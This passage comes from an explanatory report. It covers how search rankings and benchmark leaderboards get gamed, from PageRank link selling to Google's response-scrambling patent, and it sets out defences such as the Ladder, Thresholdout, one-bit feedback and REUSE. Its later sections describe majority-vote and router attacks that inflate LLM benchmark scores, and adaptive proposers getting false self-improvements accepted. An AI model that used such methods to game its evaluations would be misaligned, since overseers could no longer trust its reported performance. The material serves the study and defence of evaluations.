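Publishers can also learn from one another's pages. In *CSP* (2025), a simulator for ranking competitions, each publisher starts with a document and revises it in every round after seeing the latest ranking and its rivals' documents. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) distinguishes "black-hat" changes, such as spamming, from "white-hat" changes that do not make a document worse.

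Suppose a ranker scores pages by how close they come to an ideal number of mentions of the search term. Three pages mention the term 2, 5 and 12 times, and the page with five mentions ranks first. The ideal must be closer to 5 than to either 2 or 12, so it lies between 3.5 and 8.5. All three publishers can work this out from one ranking. A publisher who copies the winner will be at most 3.5 mentions from the ideal, while one who stays at 12 could be 8.5 away.

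Raifer and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of game. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), they showed that publishers who don't know the ideal have an equilibrium strategy of imitating the documents that ranked highest before. This strategy minimises a publisher's maximum possible regret once the ideal becomes known. Raifer and colleagues also organised competitions in which human authors gradually made their documents more like earlier winners. The theory simplifies the web by assuming that each search has a single ideal and that publishers care about only one search.

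Developers in a machine learning contest may also follow the leader, but they usually see only the leader's score, while web publishers can read the top-ranked page. Hiding the formula therefore does little to stop pages from converging. Copying spreads whatever made the top page win, whether that was a clear explanation or padding with the right phrases.

### The public PageRank score

For years, Google showed everyone one part of its formula. PageRank treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that have many recommendations themselves:

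A page's PageRank is (1 − d)/N plus d times the sum, over all pages linking to it, of each linking page's PageRank divided by the number of links on that page.

N is the number of pages on the web, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. In a web of a million pages, a page that nobody links to has a PageRank of 0.15/1,000,000, or 0.00000015. A prominent page with a PageRank of 0.001 and 50 links passes on 0.85 × 0.001/50 = 0.000017 through each link, so one link from it would multiply the unlinked page's score by more than 100.

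The first version of Google's browser toolbar made PageRank scores public in 2000, according to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*. The toolbar showed a whole number from 0 to 10, while the internal score was far more complex, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fully Turns Off Feed To Toolbar PageRank*. New values normally came out only every three to four months, according to a reply in the comments on *New Toolbar PageRanks coming*, a post by Cutts, a Google engineer.

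This feedback was coarse and slow, but it still supported a trade in links. Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score* describes how many SEO practitioners became obsessed with the score and networks formed to sell them links. The toolbar worked on any page, so buyers could see which pages' links were worth paying for, and sellers had a number to advertise. Neither had to test how a link affected rankings. A bought link is no longer a recommendation, so it is a case of causal Goodhart, like the credit history a borrower rents from a stranger.

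Google stopped updating the public PageRank score in 2013 and confirmed in 2016 that it would remove it. In Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar* (2016), Google's John Mueller attributes the removal to the score becoming less useful as the internet grew more complex, not to manipulation. Google continued to use PageRank internally, so links still helped a page to rank, but buyers could no longer use the public score to judge what a link was worth. We can't tell from this history how much the change reduced the trade in links, because Google changed many other things in the same years.

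### Scrambling the response

A search engine can't hide its rankings, but it can make them harder to interpret. *Ranking documents*, a patent that Google obtained in August 2012, describes one method. When something about a page changes, the system calculates a new rank but does not move the page there directly. During a transition period, the page's rank varies even though nothing about the page is changing. The first change in rank can be delayed, random or in the wrong direction.

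Suppose the owner of a page ranked 20th adds invisible keywords that would normally lift the page to 12th. The system instead drops it to 30th for a month. The owner decides the trick has failed and removes the keywords. This reaction is useful to Google because someone who quickly reverses a change after a fall was probably testing the ranker. According to Search Engine Land's *Patent*, the purpose of the method is to observe such reactions.

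A response in the wrong direction is harder to deal with than random noise because repeating the test won't average it away. Experimenters can wait for the transition to end, but if that takes ten weeks, someone who used to run a test every week can run only five a year in sequence. They can make up for this by testing different changes on many throwaway sites at once.

The method could also mislead honest publishers. Someone who rewrites a confusing page and then sees its ranking fall may restore the confusing version. It is unknown how often this happens or whether Google ever used the method, since companies patent many ideas they never use.

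### Limits on automated searches

Checking thousands of positions a day requires software. SerpApi, an American company, sells search results in bulk to other businesses, and PPC Land (2026) lists rank trackers among the products that depend on it. In January 2025, Google launched SearchGuard to block automated searches, and in December it sued SerpApi for getting around it. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accuses SerpApi of using large networks of bots with false and constantly changing names.

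Google, which is suing SerpApi, estimates that the company sends it hundreds of millions of requests a day and that the volume has grown by as much as 25,000% in two years (PPC Land, 2025). SerpApi denies circumventing anything and argues that Google built its own search engine by scraping the web, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. Even if the true volume is much lower, the dispute shows that per-user limits are weak when one company can look like many users.

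Google's lawsuit against SerpApi concerns copyright, not the secrecy of the ranking formula. American law prohibits people from bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that plain results, such as web addresses and short extracts, are not protected works, and permanently dismissed that part of the case. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) reports that she also found that disguising bots and solving the puzzles meant to stop them can count as circumvention, but that Google had not shown that the copyright owners of material in its results had authorised the barrier. Google filed an amended complaint in August, which the court also dismissed in November, giving Google another 21 days to amend (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against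 SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026).

The rulings leave Google free to block bots by technical means. They weaken one legal weapon against companies that get past the block.

Blocking all automated searches would make it harder for outsiders to check a search engine's quality. Bevendorff and colleagues scraped millions of results for their study, which nobody could repeat by hand.

### Leaks and court-ordered disclosure

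In 2024, documentation for some of Google's internal search software leaked. It listed thousands of attributes that the software could record about web pages, but not their weights in the ranking. A list like this saves optimisers from guessing which inputs exist, so they can design better tests. They can also waste effort on attributes that Google no longer uses or never used for ranking.

In the American government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. His remedies, set out in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), include sharing some search data with qualifying competitors. Google and the government disagreed about whether those competitors could use the data to work out how Google ranks pages.

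Google's concern about reverse engineering had some support in its own engineers' account of the system, recorded in notes that the U.S. Department of Justice published as an exhibit. According to the notes, Tangram, an algorithm for search features such as knowledge panels (the boxes of facts beside some results), was difficult to design but would be easy to reverse engineer from Google's records of searches and clicks. Those records hold an enormous number of queries and the replies to them, so a recipient could study the scoring function without submitting any queries. Google also objected to sharing its spam scores. According to Search Engine Journal, it was concerned that the scores could help people reverse engineer its ranking systems and produce more spam. The government argued in a Department of Justice filing that sharing data from Google's index, its stored catalogue of web pages,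 carried no undue risk of this kind.

The court distinguished between data and the signals Google had built from it. Momentic, a marketing agency, lists what the September 2025 opinion covers:

| Google has to share | Google can keep |
|---|---|
| A single copy of basic index data, such as web addresses and the dates when Google first saw and last visited each page | Popularity and quality signals |
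| Spam scores | |
| Data on what users click, what they hover over and how long they stay | The models and signals built from user data |

The court described the popularity and quality signals as "largely a product of engineering and innovation".

A rival search engine that reconstructs Google's ranking formula takes some of Google's business but leaves its results as useful as before, whereas publishers who learn the formula can make the results worse. The remedy gives data only to competitors, so publishers would benefit only if a competitor leaked the data or if they could infer something from the competitor's rankings.

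There has been little chance to see which side was right. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, argued in an affidavit that the disclosures would cause immediate and irreparable harm (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, 2026). At a hearing in October 2026, Mehta expressed concern that preparations for the remedies were dragging on (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Oral argument in the appeal is due in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

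### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff and colleagues studied how this optimisation affects search results. They chose searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" because many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the reviewer a commission when a reader buys something. These reviewers profit from a high rank whether or not their reviews are good.

They collected results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that only matches words, and examined ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages. The last column in the table divides the first percentage by the second.

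| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classed as reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% | 0.54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 0.71 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 0.69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 0.46 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | 0.34 |

Affiliate links are about 12 times as common in Google's results as on the web as a whole, mostly because the searches ask for reviews. The difference appears much smaller after adjusting for the number of reviews, but this estimate is rough because some pages with affiliate links are not reviews and the automatic classifier was right about 79% of the time.

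Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links on average and used more repetitive language. Among the sites that appeared most often, Bevendorff and colleagues classed 9% as spam on Startpage, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo, compared with 3% on ChatNoir. ChatNoir's share may be lower partly because nobody optimises pages for it.

Over the year, many spam sites disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links per page fell. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained their positions. Bing's results changed most, with the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had changed its ranking or benefited from Google's updates driving spam sites out of business.

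News coverage simplified the findings. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* took its headline from the complaint that prompted the study, while Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that the study says Google's results improved somewhat. There is some support for both readings, because affiliate spam on Google decreased but vocabulary became more repetitive on all three search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as a decline in text quality.

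That interpretation is open to question. The study divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the top pages were longer. Nobody asked readers whether the reviews had helped them. The study also covers only product reviews, where the incentive to manipulate rankings is unusually strong, so we can infer little from it about searches for a bus timetable or a medical symptom.

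### What constant revision buys

Updates make manipulation less profitable by shortening the time a trick works. Suppose a spammer spends 3,000 dollars and four weeks finding a trick, which then earns 1,000 dollars a week until an update ends it. If updates come every 12 weeks, the trick earns money for eight weeks and makes a profit of 5,000 dollars. If they come every six weeks, it earns money for two weeks and loses 1,000 dollars overall. The spammer breaks even if updates come every seven weeks.

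Google made eleven updates in 13 months, or about one every five weeks. At that rate, this trick would be unprofitable if every update ended it, but an update may leave it untouched. The trick would also break even sooner, in four and a half weeks, if software that writes reviews cut its cost to 500 dollars. Bevendorff and colleagues expect generative AI to make spam harder to tell from ordinary content, which would also make it harder to remove.

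Revising a ranking formula is a better way to keep it hidden than to fix its flaws. Each revision makes old test results obsolete, so optimisers have to keep testing to relearn the formula. But if the new version rewards another unreliable sign of quality, it will have a different proxy gap.

### What revision costs honest publishers

An update that removes spam can also demote good pages by mistake. If each update independently had a 5% chance of wrongly demoting a given good page, 43% of good pages would be demoted at least once in eleven updates. Real error rates are not public. Bevendorff and colleagues found that the two updates of August and September 2022 had the greatest effect on spam, but also made all the major sites lose some of their positions.

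Honest publishers also lose what they have learned, because the shop that tested its titles can't be sure the result still holds after the next update. Like the loan applicants with long memories in the theory of hidden, changing rules, publishers may even go on responding to a rule that Google has dropped. Large companies can afford to keep testing, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their pages.

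Some changes penalise arrangements that publishers regard as legitimate business. Google acts against what it calls "parasite SEO", in which a well-known site hosts another company's pages so that they benefit from its reputation. The European Commission opened an investigation into how this policy affects news publishers. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* calls the investigation misguided and says that a German court has upheld the policy in a similar case. A site may also have trouble "for a while" because a previous owner published spam under its domain name, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026).

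### Search compared with credit

| | Credit score | Search ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a query | Borrowing, repaying or waiting | Editing a page |
| Usual wait for feedback | A month or more | Hours to months |
| New identities | Fraudulent | Legal, for the price of a domain name |
| Other people's results | Private | Public |
| Changing the rule | Lenders adopt new versions at different times | The search engine can do it at any moment |
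| Evidence about the aim | Whether the borrower repaid | Clicks and raters' judgements |

The biggest practical difference between spammers and borrowers is that spammers can easily create new identities. A borrower who tries a risky trick has to live with the result for years, but a spammer can build 100 sites, try a different trick on each and abandon the 99 that fail. Bevendorff and colleagues saw this pattern in many short-lived spam sites, most of which had stopped working by the end of the study.

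A good history is still valuable in both systems, and people buy it. Some of the spam sites in the study used established domains whose previous owners had probably sold them or lost them to hijackers. A spammer who takes over such a domain gets years of reputation at once, as the customers of piggybacking companies did.

The search engine's main advantage is that it can respond quickly. It can change its formula in the same month it notices a new kind of spam, while a lender may wait two years for repayment results.

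A search engine has less reliable evidence than a lender about whether a change helped. It records which results people click and how long they stay, and its operator can pay raters to judge whether a page is relevant. Someone who buys poor headphones after reading a persuasive review may leave the same record as someone who buys good ones. Bevendorff and colleagues describe this as a gap between relevance, which search engines can measure, and usefulness, which searchers want.

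## Access rules that limit what each answer reveals

A search engine has to show everyone its rankings, but the owner of a hidden test set can choose what to return after each submission. The reply could be a mark for every case, a total score, a score only when a submission sets a record, or just a yes or no.

### Totals and rounded scores

If the owner of a yes-or-no test marked every answer right or wrong, one submission would reveal the whole key. Reporting only the total number of correct answers reveals far less. For 10,000 questions, the total carries at most 13.3 bits of information, compared with up to 10,000 for the individual marks. But a total doesn't show developers where they went wrong, whereas separate scores helped the agent that reproduced the gravitational-wave analysis find its weakest estimates.

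Lightly rounding the total gives almost no protection. When *The Ladder* came out in 2015, Kaggle typically rounded scores to five decimal places. The majority-vote attack provably works despite errors of up to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so this rounding would not protect any test with up to ten billion cases.

Even rounding scores to whole percentages can fail to stop an attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 random lists of answers to the 10,000-question test. About 68% of them score between 49.5% and 50.5%, so the attacker sees "50%" and learns almost nothing from them. The attacker can discard these lists, reverse those that show 49% or less, and take a majority vote of the roughly 317 that remain. This vote scores about 61%, slightly more than the 60% from counting all 1,000 lists equally.

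Rounding to the nearest five points would stop this version of the attack, because almost every random list would show 50%. But an attacker could avoid this, as in reconstruction, by starting close to a point where the rounded score changes. Rounding would also make the scores hard for honest developers to use. An improvement from 73% to 77% would not show, while one from 72.4% to 72.6% would look like a gain of five points.

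### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm combines rounding with a rule about when to publish a new score. The owner chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then does the following for each submission:

1. Score the submission on the hidden cases.
2. If it beats the last published score by more than the margin, round the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it.
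3. Otherwise, repeat the last published score.

With a margin of one point, a series of five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Score on the hidden cases | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 71% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 71% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 73% |

The developer cannot tell that the second submission was better than the first, or that the fourth was worse than the third. A majority-vote attacker needs this kind of information.

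The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of feedback. Each new record raises the published score by at least one point, so there can be only about 100 records, however many submissions arrive. A list of the submissions that set records, with their published scores, describes the whole history. There are therefore far fewer possible histories than if every submission received its own score, and the union bound can cover them all.

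The owner has to balance two errors when choosing the margin. A small margin allows more records, which reveal more about the test set. A large one leaves the published score further behind the best submission. With the best choice of margin for k submissions and n cases, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This "leaderboard error" is the largest difference, at any point in the contest, between the published score and the population score of the best submission so far. The Ladder's guarantee does not cover the other submissions, which is how it avoids the limit of about n² adaptive queries. No method can get the error below about √(log k / n), even if entrants fix all their submissions in advance.

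The number of submissions matters little in this formula, but the guarantee is loose. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, working through the proof gives a maximum error of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. These figures also require a margin of five or six points, which would hide most real improvements.

Blum and Hardt therefore used a different version in their experiments, with a margin that depends on how much two submissions disagree. A new submission has to beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their results across the n test cases. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 4% of 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.2 points. For two unrelated random lists, it is about 0.7 points. This version needs no tuning, but Blum and Hardt describe its test as primarily heuristic. It doesn't correct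 for the number of comparisons or for the influence of earlier feedback on the submissions.

It still resisted their simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels. They gave the attacker a better strategy for this setting, taking the vote only among lists that had set a record. The published score rose no higher than the best of the random lists would score by luck alone. Each record makes the next one harder to set, and 1,000 random lists produce only seven or eight records on average, even with no margin required.

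### The Ladder on real Kaggle submissions

Blum and Hardt tested how much the rule would disadvantage honest entrants by replaying 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality. The contest had 200 teams, 3,600 public test cases and 8,400 private ones. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped two entries on the private leaderboard and reordered three on the public one.

These changes were too small to matter. Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with the next nine on the private data, and only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons. The ordinary leaderboard was already ranking the top entry above several others that were not significantly different from it.

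The replay is good evidence that the Ladder can preserve a contest's ranking. It is weaker evidence about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because this contest had hardly any. The entrants had also chosen their submissions in response to ordinary scores, and might have worked differently if most submissions had returned no new score.

The Ladder usually keeps a separate record for each team, which assumes that nobody opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that doesn't need this assumption and runs a separate instance of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard.

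### Adding noise to the Ladder

An attacker who already knows some of the answers can obtain more scores from the Ladder. *Climbing a shaky ladder* describes a "shifted" majority attack that uses these easy cases. The attacker deliberately answers them wrongly at first, then corrects some more of them with each submission while guessing at random on the other cases. The corrections lift each submission past the record, so the attacker keeps receiving scores. With 3,000 easy cases out of 10,000 and a margin of one point, this could yield up to about 30 extra scores.

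Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison that decides whether a submission has set a record, and to the score it publishes when one has. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of the original Ladder's n^(−1/3). An owner therefore needs about 5.7 times as many cases to halve the error, rather than eight times as many.

This gain requires the noise. Hardt proved that a leaderboard cannot beat the n^(−1/3) rate if its published scores stay close to the actual test-set scores. He conjectured that the best possible rate is n^(−1/2), but showed that any improvement on his algorithm would also improve the best known methods for answering adaptive queries in general.

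In simulations of the majority-vote attack, Hardt found that adding noise about three times as large as the chance variation in scores removed most of the harm. On the 10,000-question test, that is 1.5 points of noise. The gain from 1,000 random lists would fall from ten points to about three, and the attacker would need roughly 10,000 lists to get back to ten. An honest developer's published score would typically be off by more than a point, a large error in a contest where the leaders are a tenth of a point apart.

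### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for analysts who have their own training data and want to check their findings on a hidden holdout set. The analyst submits something to measure, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and the algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the result on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
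3. If the difference is small, confirm that the training result holds up, and reveal nothing else.
4. If the difference is large, return the holdout result with noise added, and count this as one use of a limited budget.

(The paper's introduction says that step 4 returns a noisy training result. But analysts can calculate training results for themselves, so only the holdout result would tell them anything.)

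Thresholdout would have helped the analyst in the simulation based on Freedman's paradox, who chose among 10,000 meaningless variables. A meaningless variable's correlation with the label typically differs by only 0.01 or 0.02 between the training and holdout sets. With a threshold of 0.05, nearly every check would only confirm the training result, so the analyst would have to choose variables based almost entirely on the training data. A classifier that combined the 500 strongest would be right about 70% of the time on the training set and 50% on the holdout set. Because that gap exceeds the threshold, Thresholdout would return a figure close to 50%.

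The noise provides differential privacy, so no single case has much effect on any answer. Replacing one case out of 10,000 moves an average by at most 0.01 percentage points. Suppose the owner adds Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5 points, meaning that the probability of the noise falls off exponentially with its size. Replacing that case then changes the probability of any particular answer by at most about 2%. The analyst can hardly tell which cases the holdout set contains, so they can't tailor a classifier to them.

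The threshold needs noise for a similar reason. With a fixed threshold, an analyst could submit slightly different versions of a query until the reply changed, and so work out the holdout result almost exactly.

The protection weakens as noisy answers accumulate. The combined effect of one case grows with the square root of the number of answers, so after 100 answers it is roughly ten times as large as after one. Thresholdout therefore has a budget. With a holdout set of size n, it can handle a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the analyst overfits on no more than about n² of them.

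The guarantee assumes that the holdout cases are independent draws from the population and that the analyst can reach them only through the algorithm. The algorithm also works best when training results are usually trustworthy. A large neural network may get every training case right and 85% of new cases right. It is a useful classifier, but the gap between those scores would use up part of the budget at every check. Its developer would do better to compare the holdout set with a second, open validation set instead of the training set.

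Dwork and colleagues also describe a method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a classifier's holdout accuracy is at least 80%. If nearly all the answers are the expected ones, a short list of the exceptions describes the whole exchange, so few different exchanges are possible. The guarantee relies on this small number and does not require noise.

### One bit per submission

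Bertran and colleagues apply this reasoning to a version of the Ladder that returns only one bit, which tells the developer whether a submission beat the best so far. In their setup, a developer may submit up to 50 models to a test of 5,000 cases, and the exchange stops after seven improvements.

The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. To describe the feedback up to the seventh improvement, it is enough to say which six of the other 49 submissions also improved on the best. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose them. In general, the number of possible histories at improvement j is

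N = the number of ways to choose j − 1 submissions from 49.

By the bound for short descriptions, the margin of error at that improvement is

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2 × 5,000)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. Dividing a total of 5% equally among the seven improvements gives δ = 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±2.4 |
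| 2 | 49 | ±3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | ±3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | ±3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | ±4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | ±4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 |

At the first improvement, ln(2/0.007) is about 5.6. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.024, or 2.4 points. At the seventh improvement, the 14 million histories add 16.5 to the logarithm, which almost doubles the margin. With 95% confidence, all seven intervals contain their population scores.

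For comparison, a developer who fixed all 50 models in advance and saw every score would have a margin of 2.8 points. If the exchange could continue past seven improvements, up to 2⁴⁹ histories would be possible and the margin would be about 6.1 points. Bertran and colleagues also use a more precise formula for classifiers, which can shrink the intervals by up to half when accuracy is far from 50%.

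The guarantee holds only if the owner sets the limits before the exchange begins and the developer does not learn about the test cases in any other way. Honest users may lose little, since the agents in the experiments did as well with one bit as with full scores. But a developer who receives a "no" cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, and the search has to end at the seventh improvement even if better models could still be found.

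### REUSE and the cost of each promotion

The one-bit Ladder limits how wrong a score can be, but it counts any increase as an improvement, even one due to luck. This is a problem for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, REUSE, designed to ensure with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, that every change accepted during a run raises the population score.

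In each round, a proposer suggests up to K modified versions of the current system. REUSE runs them all on the same hidden cases and compares each with the current system only on the cases where their results differ. If the two were equally good, each would win about half of these cases, and the new version would win at least 60 out of 100 by luck about 2.8% of the time. Many scientific papers would accept that level of evidence, but REUSE requires stronger evidence because it tests many versions on the same cases. If more than one version passes, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer learns which version won, if any, but sees no scores.

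REUSE divides its total permitted chance of error, α, among all the comparisons that could arise under every possible history of promotions. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K^(p + 1)],

where H is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion. Any of the K candidates could have won each of those rounds, which accounts for K^p of the histories. The remaining factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates. The terms in t and p make the shares add up to no more than α, however long the run lasts.

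With α = 5% and eight candidates, each first-round comparison's share of α is 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. If half of that share goes to the promotion test and half to a lower bound on the gain, a new version must win at least 67 of 100 disputed cases. REUSE adds up these lower bounds to certify the system's total improvement, but withholds the result from the proposer until the run ends.

The standard rises as the run continues. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

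√(2 × share of cases in dispute × ln(2 / permitted error) / n).

The table applies it to a test of 10,000 cases on which the two versions differ 10% of the time.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Smallest reliably detectable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 3 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 6 | 3.4 points |

Each promotion raises the standard more than a failed round does, because it multiplies the number of possible histories. This is a problem for developers, because a system that has already improved a lot usually has only small improvements left to find. Sun and colleagues show that some increase in the standard is unavoidable for a class of rules like theirs, because without it an adaptive proposer would eventually get a false improvement accepted.

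Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a public forest dataset, in which a program predicts whether a plot of land has one particular type of tree cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds and had access to results on a separate development set. They repeated the process 30 times for each of two hidden test set sizes, and used 50,000 further cases to measure the true effect of every promotion. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on those cases.

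| Rule | Gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs | Gain, 10,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the highest scorer | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Elite, an evolutionary search | 6.72 points | 89 | 6.85 points | 59 |
| Test each change at the 5% level | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Divide 5% equally among all comparisons | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
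| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

Elite with 2,000 cases had the highest rate of false promotions, at 20.7%. REUSE had none in about 270 promotions across both test sizes, so its true rate in this setting is probably below about 1%.

The experiment gives weaker support to the elaborate counting of histories. The simpler rule that divides 5% equally among all comparisons also made no false promotions, although its formal guarantee does not cover adaptive proposals. REUSE did much better than this rule on the smaller test, perhaps partly because it assigns a quarter of its error budget to the first round, when large improvements are easiest to find.

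False promotions also did little damage here. Always promoting the highest scorer produced the same final gain as REUSE, though with 2,000 cases its estimate of that gain was 0.43 points too high, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. So the main benefit of REUSE in this experiment was a trustworthy record of which changes had worked. That could matter more where a bad change is hard to reverse, but Sun and colleagues tested only one classification task.

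### When there are several ways to be best

The Ladder reveals little because only a few submissions can set a record on a single scale. Many benchmarks now report several criteria, such as mathematics, coding and safety, and let users choose how to weight them. Allouah and Duchi show that this can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

They give an example with two criteria and three models, submitted in order. The figures below are error rates, so lower is better.

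| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

On a leaderboard that weights its criteria equally, model B beats model A but model C sets no record, so C's developer learns nothing new. If users can choose the weights, C is the best model for anyone who cares only about the second criterion, so all three submissions produce new feedback.

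The owner can't avoid this by checking only the weights requested so far. If a user asks about the first criterion when C arrives, C looks useless, but a leaderboard that discarded C would give the wrong answer to the next user, who asks about the second. Allouah and Duchi's own algorithm, the Frontier Ladder, therefore keeps a submission if it clearly improves on the earlier ones under at least one permitted weighting. It adds noise both to this check and to the results it keeps.

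The amount of data the owner needs depends on how many submissions, one after another, can become the best by a clear margin. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, this number grows in proportion to the number of criteria, and is at most 51 with five criteria and a margin of ten points. If users can mix the criteria in any proportions, the number can grow exponentially.

Allouah and Duchi's main theorem turns this into a required number of test cases, for a fixed level of accuracy:

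- With a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles it.
- Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of that logarithm, the requirement grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The same increase then multiplies it by about 32.

The second rate is the same as the rate for answering every adaptive query accurately, so the Ladder loses its advantage. The square-root requirement applies even if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only an approximately best model for each weighting, because an attacker can submit pairs of models and learn from which one wins.

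These are worst-case results, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They divided each benchmark's questions into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part. A third part served only to choose two existing models with different strengths. The attack then worked as follows:

1. Build thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random.
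2. Submit the routers and collect whatever feedback the leaderboard releases.
3. Keep the routers that the feedback shows to be promising.
4. Build a final router that sends each question to the model that most of these routers chose.

The majority vote here is over choices between models instead of answers. Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard published a new overall result only when a router set a record. With "Pareto" feedback, it published a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

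An attack's score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table shows the gap that one attack in ten met or exceeded. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, single score | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
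|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

In 250 trials on each of four benchmarks, no final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Pareto feedback did worse than single-score feedback on all four, but single-score feedback also did poorly. Publishing only record scores is not enough if even the smallest increase counts as a record.

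On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a point reduced the share of false winners from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the share further, but they can hide real improvements.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and no honest developer would submit thousands of random routers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But their results weaken the argument that detailed leaderboards are safe because older single-score ones held up well. Allowing only a few fixed weightings would reduce the risk, but it would make the leaderboard less useful to people with other priorities.

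### Reconstruction and the proxy gap

Sparse feedback also slows reconstruction of the answer key. A Ladder with a one-point margin usually returns no new score when an attacker changes a single answer. Under the one-bit rule, with 50 submissions and seven improvements, the replies together can carry about 24 bits. On a yes-or-no test with 5,000 answers and a random key, an attacker could not reliably recover more than 24 answers, whatever the queries.

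None of these rules reduces the proxy gap, because they all use the population score as the ground truth. If an essay grader rewarded long words, the Ladder would publish the inflated scores accurately, Thresholdout would confirm them, and REUSE could correctly certify a change that made the words even longer.

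## Access rules that limit who may ask, how often and of which score

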